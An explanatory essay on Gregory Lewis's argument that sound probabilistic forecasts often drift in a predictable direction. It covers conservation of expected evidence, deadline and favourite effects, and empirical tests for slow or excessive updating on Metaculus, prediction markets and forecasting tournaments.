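# Gregory Lewis's "Rational predictions often update predictably": when a sound forecast drifts in one direction

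## The post and the objection it answers

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of some future event as a number, such as an 80% chance that a government will fall within the year. Forecasters revise the number as news arrives. Quite often the revisions all go in one direction, say from 60% to 63%, 69% and 72%, and then the event happens. This looks suspicious because if an onlooker could have guessed that the forecast would keep rising, so could the forecaster, and a better forecaster, it seems, would have started higher.

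In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis argued that this suspicion rests on a mistake. The post appeared on 15 May 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and again on Lewis's own site in December 2023. Lewis writes mostly about biological risk and occasionally about forecasting. In 2020, for example, he published an article on reducing global catastrophic biological risks and a post on the difficulty of judging forecasters.

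A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it at a given time. Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the events to which they gave 80% happen. Lewis holds that even a well-calibrated forecaster's credences can drift, or move in a direction that someone could have guessed beforehand, and that they commonly do on the usual sorts of question. If so, a forecast that keeps moving in one direction is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Lewis did not present this as a discovery. Regular forecasters may already have known it from practice, and Lewis wrote the post for everybody else.

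### Kyiv and the arrival of AI

Lewis was responding to two complaints about drifting forecasts. One came from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reviewed recent forecasts of the war in Ukraine. Several of these forecasts were from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates. On 28 February, four days after the Russian invasion, the combined estimate of the chance that Kyiv would fall by April was 69%. It then fell almost every day, reaching 14% two weeks later.

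Alexander found this odd by comparison with share prices. If a share fell every day for twenty days, someone should notice the pattern by about the tenth day and bet on a further fall, which would lower the price at once and end the pattern. Alexander wondered whether the drift came from the way Metaculus combines predictions, with old ones staying in the average while new ones slowly lowered it. But a market price should not have that kind of lag, and a similar slide had occurred on Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. The price of a contract on Volodymyr Zelenskyy losing the presidency by late April had fallen from 63% to 20%.

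Alexander then considered four explanations. Ukraine might have had a long run of independent lucky days, which seemed unlikely. Russia might have been weak all along, and each day added a little more evidence of this, but after ten such days people should have expected the eleventh and adjusted immediately. Forecasters might have been too slow to change their minds, or they might have been too quick, as each day's Ukrainian propaganda persuaded them a little more.

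Alexander later updated the post with an answer from a commenter called HouseAlwaysWins, who proposed a forecast of whether a single nucleus of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, will have decayed by 1 April. The forecast falls each day that the nucleus survives and jumps to 100% if it decays. Neither change implies bad reasoning. HouseAlwaysWins wrote that forecasts may have "story arcs", provided that the expected change is zero.

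That explains the direction of the Kyiv forecast better than its size. Suppose forecasters had assumed a constant daily risk of the city falling and learned nothing from the fighting except that it hadn't fallen yet. Two weeks of survival would then have lowered their forecast from 69% to about 48%. The rest of the drop, to 14%, needs another explanation, and news of the stalled Russian advance is the obvious candidate. The iodine example shows only that a steady fall doesn't have to mean something is wrong with a forecast, so Alexander could still be right to suspect that forecasters took in such news too slowly.

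Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and on Bayesian reasoning (holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by the rules of probability), made the other, harsher complaint on 18 April 2022, after the date that Metaculus users expected for an early form of general AI had moved about five years closer. Jotto999 (2022) reproduced the remark in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, and Lewis put it in a footnote. Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian updates years before other people, watches them follow in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and so spends the rest of life on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

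Readers disagreed about what this meant. One commenter on the EA Forum thought Lewis had misread a narrow claim about AI, that recent advances in machine learning should not have surprised forecasters as much as they did. Another replied that the words plainly concern updating in general. The same split appeared in the comments under Jotto999's post. Zack_M_Davis took Yudkowsky to mean that the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016 had already shown what Metaculus users learned only from the AI systems of 2022. MondSemmel pointed to the pattern of the updates, in which the expected dates kept getting nearer, when a random walk would occasionally have moved them back.

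Yudkowsky's wording supports Lewis's reading, since he described a better Bayesian's whole life and treated the random walk as the mark of sanity, but the occasion supports the narrower one. On the narrower reading the remark may be fair, because Lewis's argument doesn't show that AI forecasters were quick enough. Who had foreseen the change in AI dates is a separate dispute. As a general standard for rational belief, though, the random walk is wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point a year later, in May 2023, about an unnamed "prominent doomer" who had used the phrase about sane people with self-respect. Carlsmith complained that this person had left out the words "in expectation" while certainly knowing that they belonged there.

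### The objection in steps

Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky set out in full the reasoning that makes drift look irrational. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A rational forecaster uses all the evidence available.
2. If the forecaster can foresee that a forecast will probably rise, that fact is itself available evidence.
3. So the forecaster should raise the forecast now, and keep raising it until no foreseeable rise remains.
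4. So nobody can foresee which way a rational forecast will move next.

The reasoning is tempting partly because careful people say things very close to it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry that several editors maintain, tells readers who can anticipate an update in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now". If the conclusion held, a rational forecast would follow something like a symmetric random walk, which is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount at each step, as when a coin toss moves it one point up for heads and one point down for tails. Such a walk will fall twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so a track like the one for Kyiv looks damning to anyone who has this model in mind.

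There is a sound rule behind the objection, and Lewis accepts it. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences that one expects to hold later, each weighted by its probability. Writing p for the present credence and E[...] for a weighted average of this kind:

p = E[p later]

Yudkowsky named the rule in the 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but the mathematics is older. Probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites Goldstein's 1983 work for it.

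The proof takes two lines for a single yes-or-no observation. Let H be the claim and let E, when written by itself, be the observation, for example that the next opinion poll shows the president ahead.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because the poll either shows the president ahead or does not. The second line applies the definition of conditional probability to each term. Its right-hand side is the average of the credences the forecaster will hold after each result, weighted by the chance of that result. The left-hand side is the forecaster's credence today.

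The proof assumes that the forecaster will respond to the evidence as the rules of probability require, so it does not apply to people who know that they will not. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once they are aboard. That person has no reason to raise their estimate of the risk today, because the later fear will not be a response to evidence.

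A martingale is a sequence that obeys the rule at every step, so its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The symmetric random walk is a special kind of martingale in which a rise is exactly as likely as a fall and the two are the same size. Conservation of expected evidence implies neither condition, and one EA Forum commenter corrected Yudkowsky on this point. Forecasts in general could not meet both conditions, because probabilities stop at 0% and 100% and a credence of 95%, for example, can fall by ten points but not rise by that much.

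### The average change and the likely change

The objection fails because a forecast that will probably rise should not always be raised now. A forecaster has reason to raise it now if the average of the possible later forecasts is higher than the present one. That average depends on how large each possible rise or fall would be, as well as how likely it is.

Lewis describes a forecaster at 80% who expects, most of the time, to be slightly higher in a week and, less often, to be a good deal lower. One commenter on the EA Forum wrote that this sentence had turned a conviction that Lewis was wrong into full agreement. Numbers make it easier to check. Suppose that there is a 5-in-6 chance that next week's news will lift the forecast to 82% and a 1-in-6 chance that it will cut it to 70%. The average is then

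5/6 × 82% + 1/6 × 70% = 80%

and the forecaster obeys the rule exactly, while knowing that the next move will be upward five times in six. The two-point rise and the ten-point fall balance because the rise is five times as likely and a fifth as large. Statisticians call this lopsidedness skew.

Suppose the forecaster follows the advice to update at once and moves to 82% today. The news has not changed, so next week's credence still averages 80%, and the forecaster now expects to come down by two points. Updating early to remove a harmless drift has therefore broken the rule that the objection appealed to.

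A sound forecast can therefore easily move in the same direction many times in a row. If a forecast starts at 80% and each week either rises two points, with probability 5/6, or falls ten, with probability 1/6, the chance that it rises five weeks in a row to 90% is about 40%, compared with about 3% in a symmetric random walk. Similarly, a forecast that has a 97% chance of falling slightly each day, and otherwise jumps up far enough to keep the expected change at zero, will fall on twenty consecutive days more than half the time. Alexander's first explanation for Kyiv, a string of independent lucky days, looked so improbable only because it assumed that quiet days were rare.

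Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. There is a 99% chance that this person's credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. Few people would call this person irrational for not going to 100% before opening the paper.

Yudkowsky had already explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low probability of strong evidence in the other, and that someone very confident of a theory can gain only a little confidence from seeing it confirmed. The AI Alignment Forum entry also describes this balance correctly, a few paragraphs before its advice to update now. That advice is right if "anticipate" means expecting a change on average, but if it means only that one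 direction is likelier, the advice contradicts the rest of the entry.

The comparison with share prices misleads for the same reason. An efficient market rules out expected profit, but a price can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. A contract that pays $100 if the event happens might cost $80 today and, next week, either $82 (with a five-in-six chance) or $70. A trader who buys today will probably gain $2 but could lose $10, and the average profit is zero, so no one has a reason to bid the price up. In Alexander's story, a trader who notices the Kyiv forecast sliding and bets against the city's fall at 40% will gain a point or two on most days, but will lose sixty points on the day that Russian troops take the capital.

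Even ordinary assets can show the pattern. For a long time, investors in Mexican pesos earned more than investors in dollars, which looked like a risk-free profit until Mexico devalued the peso. Shares also have no closing date, whereas the Kyiv question had to end at 0% or 100% by April. Lewis suggests options as a better financial comparison. An option is a right to buy or sell at a set price until a set date. It typically loses value as that date approaches, and people don't conclude from this that its buyers were foolish.

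To establish that drift is common as well as permissible, Lewis must show that forecasts usually have lopsided prospects. He finds such prospects in questions with a deadline and in questions where one outcome is already the favourite.

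## Why forecasts drift: deadlines and favourites

### Deadlines

A deadline question asks whether something will happen before a given date, for example whether a head of state will die or a war will break out by the end of the year. Forecasting sites ask a great many of these. Lewis starts with the simplest kind, in which the event could come at any time and no day is riskier than another. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Write h for the hazard (roughly, the chance per day that the event happens) and T for the deadline. As long as the event has not happened, the forecast on day t should be

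p(t) = 1 − exp(−h(T − t))

The term exp(−h(T − t)) is the chance that the event does not happen in the remaining days. That chance grows as the days run out, so the forecast falls, as it does for the iodine nucleus.

Suppose the forecast starts at 10% with 100 days to go. Lewis gives no figures for such a case, but the formula supplies them. The chance that the event happens on the first day is about 0.1%, which would send the forecast to 100%. Otherwise, with a probability of 99.9%, it slips to about 9.9%. With another digit or two, the average comes out as it should:

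99.895% × 9.905% + 0.105% × 100% = 10%

After 50 quiet days the forecast will be about 5%, and after 90 about 1%. For nine in ten questions of this kind, the forecast will fall every day until the question closes at zero.

A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an online analysis of Metaculus forecasts, describes a case in which everybody knows the odds. Somebody rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and a market asks whether a zero will come up within ten days. The market opens at about 65%. If no zero appears, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and 0%, even if traders react to every roll immediately. The daily falls grow from four points to ten because the chance of a zero on each roll stays the same while the jump to 100% that a zero would cause gets larger, and a larger jump needs a larger fall to balance it.

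The forecast drifts upward if the sudden event would make the claim less likely. The same commenter gives the example of a company whose shares cost $100 when another company offers to buy it for $200 a share. The price jumps to about $170 and then rises gradually towards $200 as the closing date approaches, since each day leaves less time for the deal to collapse. If the deal collapses, the price drops back to about $100.

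Lewis also compares the drift to the gradual loss of value in options, which traders call time decay. The arithmetic is similar. A contract that pays $100 if the 10% event happens should cost $10 at the start. On the first day, its owner will almost certainly lose a little under ten cents, but has about one chance in 950 of gaining $90. Options are a less close comparison than the die, because the price of the underlying share changes every day, and those changes can easily outweigh a day's decay.

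*Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a short forum post, describes advice from rationalists (members of the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) that someone who sees a belief creep steadily in one direction should move straight to where it seems to be heading. Lewis points out that this advice produces overconfidence on a deadline question. If 100 separate questions each deserve 10% and a forecaster gives them all 1% on the first day, about ten of the events will happen, though the forecaster expected only one.

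Cutting the forecast to 1% on the first day worsens the expected Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 1% can expect 0.098, compared with 0.090 for one who says 10% and 0.100 for one who says zero. Over a hundred such questions, the forecaster who cuts early ends up slightly closer to the truth on ninety and much further from it on the other ten. The forecast should fall only as days pass without the event. Leaving it at 10% until the last week would also be a mistake, because by then the right figure is below 1%.

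In practice, hazards are seldom constant, and forecasters seldom know them. If most of the danger lies near the deadline, early quiet days are weak evidence and the forecast barely moves. If the forecaster is unsure how large the hazard is, quiet days also count as evidence that it is small, so the forecast falls faster than it would from the passage of time alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of happening within 100 days. The forecast starts at 50%. After 30 quiet days it should be about 32%, compared with 38% if it had started at 50% with a known, constant hazard. So even on a pure deadline question, a forecast can fall more steeply than the simple formula predicts without the forecaster having been slow to update.

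### Favourites

Lewis argues that drift is much more general than the effect of deadlines, because "your current credence governs the bias in its expected future updates". This answers a sceptic who might dismiss the deadline effect as a quirk of how people write the questions, since the passing of time no longer has this mechanical effect if you ask when something will happen rather than whether it will happen by June.

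The slogan applies when the present forecast is not 50% and later forecasts will be better informed, either because new evidence will arrive or because the forecaster will have thought for longer. Under these conditions, Lewis expects a forecast above 50% to rise more often than it falls, and one below 50% to fall more often than it rises.

Lewis's example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January of that year, Metaculus users gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. The election had a fixed date, so the passage of time alone was not evidence about who would win, but forecasts would improve as polls became more reliable and the state of the economy became clearer. A forecaster at 60% presumably got there because most of the evidence so far favoured Macron, and Lewis infers that the next piece of evidence will probably favour him too. If it does, the forecast might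 rise to 63%. If it doesn't, the forecast might fall further, to 54%, because the evidence would be more surprising. Lewis doesn't say how likely each result is, but conservation of expected evidence requires their probability-weighted average to be 60%, so the rise must have a probability of two thirds.

Lewis also gives a more abstract argument. If a forecaster whose forecast was 60% suddenly became omniscient, the forecast would rise to 100% with a probability of 60% and fall to 0% with a probability of 40%, so a rise is more likely than a fall. Lewis holds that learning only a little more is a smaller step towards omniscience and should have a similar upward bias.

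The part about omniscience is correct, and follows from what it means to give something a 60% chance. The part about smaller steps is doubtful, and some calculations that are not in Lewis's post show why. Take an opinion poll that points to the eventual winner with accuracy a, whichever candidate that is. For a forecaster with credence p,

chance of a rise = 1/2 + 2 × (p − 1/2) × (a − 1/2)

When a forecast is at 60%, a perfectly accurate poll has a 60% chance of raising it, as in the omniscience argument. A poll that is right 70% of the time has a 54% chance of raising it, and a poll that is right 55% of the time has a 51% chance. That last poll would move the forecast to about 65% or 55%. This is a fair-sized move for one piece of news, but its direction is hardly more predictable than a coin toss. Lewis is right about the direction of the bias here, but most news is weak evidence, and for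 weak evidence of this symmetric kind the bias nearly disappears.

A forecast can be more likely to finish high than low without any single step being more likely to go up. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post by Thomas Kwa, considers a credence that follows a symmetric random walk in one-point steps until it reaches 0% or 100%. Kwa calculates that this takes about 2,500 steps on average from a start of 50%. From 60%, it would take about 2,400, and the credence would end at 100% in 60% of cases because it has only 40 points to climb and 60 to fall.

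This makes the Macron example puzzling, because the forecast had a two-thirds chance of rising, more than even a perfect poll would give. Lewis's numbers imply that the news favours Macron 70% of the time if he is going to win and about 62% of the time if he is going to lose. Good news is common either way, so it moves the forecast only a little, while bad news is rarer and moves it more. If a forecaster who gives Macron only a 40% chance receives the same news, that forecast has a 65% chance of rising, although by Lewis's rule it should probably fall. Most of the upward drift in the example therefore comes from the kind of news Lewis imagined, and very little comes from Macron's being the favourite.

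### When favourites probably fall

With a different kind of news the favourite's chances will probably go down. Suppose that a candidate's only serious rival may withdraw next week. If the rival withdraws, which has a probability of 20%, the candidate is certain to win, and if not, the race is even. The forecast today is

20% × 100% + 80% × 50% = 60%

The candidate is the favourite, and next week's forecast will be better informed, so both of Lewis's conditions hold. Yet the forecast has an 80% chance of falling by ten points.

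Deadline questions provide natural examples of drift. The die market opens at 65% and has a nine-in-ten chance of being lower the next day. For an event with a constant hazard and a 90% chance of happening within 100 days, whether the forecast will probably have risen or fallen depends on when one checks it.

| Days from now | Chance that the forecast is higher | Forecast if the event has not happened |
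|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 21% | 87.4% |
| 31 | 51% | 79.6% |
| 60 | 75% | 60.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% |

Tomorrow the forecast will almost certainly be lower. After about 30 days the event will more likely than not have happened, so from then on the forecast is more likely to have risen to 100% than to have fallen. The omniscience argument is right about the last row of the table but wrong about the direction of change in the first.

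*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) gives an economic model of this drift. A person does not know which of two states of the world, R or L, is true, and can watch two sources of news. One source can produce a conclusive breakthrough only if R is true. While the person watches it and no breakthrough comes, their credence p in R falls at the rate λp(1 − p), where λ measures how often breakthroughs arrive when R is true. The other source can produce a breakthrough only if L is true, so watching it without seeing one raises p at the same rate. The direction of the drift therefore depends only on which source the person watches. Their credence affects the speed, which is greatest at 50%, where Lewis's rule predicts no bias. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) applies this structure to new technologies. If only a valuable technology can produce a breakthrough, the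 public becomes more pessimistic about the technology while waiting for one.

Credence can still affect drift indirectly, because it influences which evidence people choose to look at. In Che and Mierendorff's model, when information is easy to get, people who are fairly sure of R do best to watch a source that makes them surer when it reports nothing, while people near the middle do best to watch one that makes them doubt their first opinion when it reports nothing. A forecaster at 60% could easily be in the second group, and would then expect their forecast to drift down. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) has a related result about people who decide how much more evidence to collect after seeing the first results. Most of them can end up below their starting estimate, even though the average across everyone stays the same.

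Carlsmith defends a milder version of Lewis's claim, that in many situations, though not all, people should expect new evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who is 90% sure Trump will win an election, and who thinks the winner of an upcoming debate usually wins the election, should expect Trump to win the debate and their own confidence to rise. This seems right, and the example has the same structure as the symmetric poll, with a high credence and an accurate signal.

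In one of the exceptions that Carlsmith gives, which came from Katja Grace, the passengers in a boat are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, they will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 8% now, but it will probably rise to 10% after a mile, because there is an 80% chance that they will find no sign. They expect to become more worried about dying, even though they think it is unlikely.

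In Grace's other example, the forecast changes direction partway. A driver plans to start a long trip at 3 p.m., with a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. The estimated chance of an accident that day rises slowly as 3 p.m. approaches and the trip stays on, then falls during the drive as fewer miles remain. Carlsmith notes that such cases need the evidence to come in a particular order. If the passengers could hear from upstream how big the waterfall was, their fear would probably start to fall much sooner.

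### Demski's version

Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) covered the same misunderstanding more briefly, three years before Lewis's post. The first mistake on Demski's list is the belief that people cannot predict the direction in which they will update. Demski says this belief is often approximately true, and exactly true in symmetric cases, where the starting credence is 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

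Demski's counterexample is a universal law that someone mostly believes. A single exception would destroy the belief, and each observation without one strengthens it slightly. Demski concludes that people can be as confident that their belief will rise as they are in the law. They can be even more confident, because a false law may also survive the next test. If someone has 90% credence in the law, and a false law would fail the next test one time in five, their credence has a 98% chance of rising, to about 92%.

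Demski's law is an example of a favourite that drifts upward, so a reader who saw only that example might infer Lewis's rule. One reader worried that it would teach people that certainty usually leads to greater certainty, and offered a counterexample about a bus stop. The buses are reliable but come only once an hour, and a passenger is fairly sure of arriving on time. Each minute without a bus makes it slightly more likely that something has gone wrong, so the passenger's confidence will probably fall during the next minute.

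Demski's short treatment, however, is the more careful of the two on this question. Demski never claims that the starting credence sets the direction of drift, and the condition about symmetric evidence guards against that reading. A forecast can start at 50% and still drift. In a comment on Kwa's post, Lawrence imagines a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no other evidence on the way. That forecast falls almost every week, by about a tenth of a percentage point on average.

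The mistake persists in recent papers. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether the beliefs that language models express shift predictably as the models reason, and informally described the rule as a ban on predictable directions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) contains the same statement. The loose wording does little harm to He and colleagues' results, because their formula requires only that the average change be zero. They considered a test of direction alone but rejected it because it ignored the size of the changes and gave seemingly random results.

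Lewis concedes part of the case against the slogan by adding "all else equal" to the inference that the next piece of evidence will favour the favourite. A footnote describes a forecaster who expects Macron to win despite a weak economy. This forecaster thinks the next piece of news will probably help Macron, but the next piece of economic news will probably hurt him. If growth figures are due tomorrow, a 60% forecast of a Macron win will probably fall when they are released.

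The footnote still assumes that news as a whole tends to support the favourite. In the die market and in the case of the rival who may withdraw, the next day's or week's evidence as a whole will probably go against the favourite. The same is true of Lewis's own deadline questions whenever they start above 50%, and Lewis does not reconcile them with the slogan.

Lewis's main argument still holds, because it requires only that sound forecasts often drift, and nearly all of these counterexamples do. But an onlooker cannot tell from the number alone which way to expect a forecast to move. Someone who watches a 60% forecast fall for ten days has to find out what news the forecaster was waiting for and how soon it was likely to come.

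## How to tell sound drift from slow updating

Most people review a forecast only after they know how the question resolved. By then, even a sound forecast tends to look as though it had been moving toward the outcome all along, so anyone checking for slow updating has to allow for this.

### Hindsight

Suppose a sound forecaster gives an event a probability of p today and will give it some other probability, q, next month. The possible values of q average p. Among the cases in which the event goes on to happen, however, the average is higher, because a sound forecast of 80% comes true twice as often as a sound forecast of 40%. To find the average among those cases, each value of q has to count in proportion to its own size:

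E[q, given that the event happens] = E[q × q]/p = p + Var(q)/p

Var(q) is the variance of q, the average squared distance between q and p. The last step holds because E[q × q] equals p² + Var(q). If the event does not happen, the average of q is p − Var(q)/(1 − p).

In the Macron example, a 60% forecast moves to 63% with a probability of two thirds and to 54% otherwise. The variance of the next forecast is 0.0018, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 0.003, the average rise if Macron is going to win. The next forecast therefore averages 60.3% if he is going to win and about 59.6% if he is going to lose. One piece of news barely separates these averages, but the spread of possible forecasts grows over the months. Once later forecasts typically lie 20 points from the original 60%, they average 67% if he is going to win and 50% if he is going to lose.

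If someone collects questions that ended in "yes" and finds that the forecasts mostly rose, they have therefore learned nothing about the forecasters. They would need to choose the questions by something known beforehand, such as the topic or the opening forecast.

The same thing happens with estimates of quantities. A commenter on the EA Forum gave the example of an unusually effective vaccine. Suppose researchers expect it to be 60% effective, the truth is 90%, and their first estimate carries as much weight as one trial. On average, their estimate will be 75% after one trial, then 80%, 82.5% and 84%. The researchers had no reason to expect this rise at the start, when the vaccine seemed as likely to be worse than 60% as better, even though the rise can look like slow updating afterward.

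### Lewis's tests and a reply

Sluggish updating means moving a forecast by less than the evidence warrants, so later moves tend to go in the same direction. Lewis suggests two ways to detect it, both of which need a track record over many questions. The first is to check calibration, which should hold both for opening forecasts and for forecasts revised many times. If events given an 80% chance happen 90% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident. The second is to check whether underconfidence grows with each revision.

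A slow updater's error might grow as reports arrive. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives reports that should each multiply the odds by four, but only doubles the odds each time. After one favourable report, the forecaster says 67% when the right figure is 80%. After two, the forecaster says 80% when the right figure is 94%. The opening forecast is fine, so the error comes only from the revisions.

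These tests detect people who update only part of the way, but miss people who update fully but late. A forecaster who publishes last week's sound forecast every Monday is perfectly calibrated, since events that deserved 80% last week still happen 80% of the time. They also miss some people who update too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe someone who forgets all but the latest piece of evidence and forecasts from that. This person constantly changes their mind and never grows more certain, yet is well calibrated at every stage.

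The best reply to Lewis in the EA Forum comments accepted the mathematics but argued that drift is still some evidence of sluggishness. The commenter guessed that the drift people had observed was about twice as likely if Metaculus users update sluggishly than if they update correctly, but admitted to having made this ratio up. Using that ratio, someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that users were sluggish should raise it to 33%, and someone who began at 50% should go to 67%.

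This seems right in principle, and it is compatible with Lewis's conclusion that drift is an unreliable sign of irrationality. But the ratio must depend heavily on the question. On a deadline question with a constant hazard, a sound forecast falls every day until the event happens. A daily fall therefore can't be more likely under slow updating, so an onlooker could distinguish slow from sound updating only by how steeply the forecast falls, if at all.

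The commenter also thought sluggish updating was common, partly because they found it hard to avoid. Lewis guessed that weaker forecasters usually err the other way, by being overconfident and reacting too much to recent news. Neither offered data, but others have collected some.

### Momentum and movement

In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster who writes as SimonM took up Alexander's puzzle about Kyiv by checking about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. If the site were slow, a rise in the combined forecast one day should tend to precede another rise the next. SimonM found that a forecast that rose one day fell, on average, the next. SimonM attributed this to noise on questions with few predictions, where one odd entry shifts the combined forecast and later ones shift it back. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1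 between one day's change and the next, but it vanished over two days, and SimonM was not fully convinced it was real. A correlation of 0.1 would explain only about 1% of the variation in the next day's change.

Augenblick and Rabin, both economists, devised a test that uses the whole path of a forecast. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. For one step from p to q:

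E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

Both steps use only the rule that q averages p, so the result holds for sound forecasts whether or not they drift.

Their simplest case is a forecast of whether two fair coins will both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, as it should.

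Too much movement for the certainty gained suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before. Too little suggests that they underreact, or tend to read new evidence as support for what they already think. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Observations | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
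| The baseball website Fangraphs, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Sports betting on the exchange Betfair, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers, many of whom came from professional societies and research centres, moved their forecasts 20% too much. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Fangraphs, which estimates a team's chances from the results of similar past games, moved about 7% too little. The betting market was nearly right, and its ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. Slow updating therefore doesn't look widespread, least of all among the human forecasters.

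### When the final jump is missing

Movement tests can go badly wrong on deadline questions if the records are incomplete. In the earlier example, a question opens at 10% with a constant hazard and 100 days to run. In the nine cases out of ten where nothing happens, the forecast falls by about 0.1 percentage points a day, and the squared changes add up to only about 0.0001, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. Nearly all the movement that balances this fall comes from the remaining case in ten, where the forecast's jump to 100% contributes about 0.9.

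If a website closes the question when the event happens and never records the 100%, the leaps disappear from the data, and a sound forecaster appears to have moved about a thousandth as much as they should. An analyst would conclude that the forecaster updates far too slowly. A test for momentum would also mislead, because without the leaps each small fall seems to predict another. The analyst can safely end the record on a date fixed in advance, but not just before a leap.

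Augenblick and Rabin show that, even with complete records, no amount of steady creeping on one question is enough to reject sound updating, because a sound forecast is likely to creep on some kinds of question. If the Kyiv forecast fell from 69% to 14% in fourteen equal steps, its movement was about 0.02, while uncertainty fell by about 0.09. That looks slow, but we would expect the same path if the forecasters had faced a real chance each day of a large upward jump that never came. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which requires about 34 questions that open at 10% and are followed to the end.

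### Small steps

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied over 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 people who forecast independently on 481 questions about world politics. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question could not create a link between the two.

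The most accurate people revised often and by small amounts. Those who revised more often than the median, and by less than the median amount, had an average Brier score of 0.292, against 0.432 for those who made rare, large revisions. (These scores count the error on both "yes" and "no", so their scale is double that of the Brier scores given earlier.) People who made small revisions had better opening forecasts and so had less to correct, while people who revised often started no better than others but improved more over time.

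This fits Lewis's account, because most deadline questions require frequent small revisions, and Atanasov and colleagues judged that timing mattered to 92% of the questions in the tournament. On questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, forecasters who updated in smaller steps were clearly more accurate. On the remaining questions, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though far fewer forecasters had answered enough of them to be included in the analysis.

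Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether forecasters should have made larger revisions. They recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Larger revisions would have improved the average score, but only by 0.3%, and smaller ones would have worsened it by up to 4%, so the forecasters updated slightly too little. But when the researchers applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, they found that forecasters moved too much on average, and that only those who took small steps came close to the right amount.

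The two findings can both be true, because the movement test also picks up bad opening forecasts. Someone who says 5% for events that happen 15% of the time, and never revises, will show average movement of about 0.14 once the questions close. That is nearly three times the 0.05 that their opening uncertainty allows, even though they ignored all the news. Similar errors may explain part of the 20% excess among Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers, but probably not all of it. When they left out the final move to 0% or 100%, the ratio rose to 1.32, although on deadline questions the omission should normally lower it, so the revisions themselves must have been too large for the certainty they brought.

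Whether people react too little or too much may also depend on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, showed participants the monthly growth in the share price of an imaginary firm. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones. Participants estimated either how likely the firm was to be good or what its growth would be next month. Both tasks have the same correct number, since a 70% chance of a good firm implies an expected growth of 70. When judging the firm, people reacted too little in 61% of answers and too much in 24%, and they often left their estimate unchanged. When predicting growth, they reacted too little in 40% and too much in 54%, and many answered 100 or 0, as if one month's figure had shown for certain whether the firm was good. So Lewis's guess and the commenter's can both be right, even for the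 same people and the same evidence.

### Markets and language models

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi are often too close to 50%. This is the underconfidence that Lewis's calibration test is meant to detect. A political contract priced at 80 cents is, on average, worth more than that, so a buyer could expect to profit as the price drifts up. Slow reaction to news is only one possible reason, because traders may also be unwilling to tie up money for months to earn a few cents.

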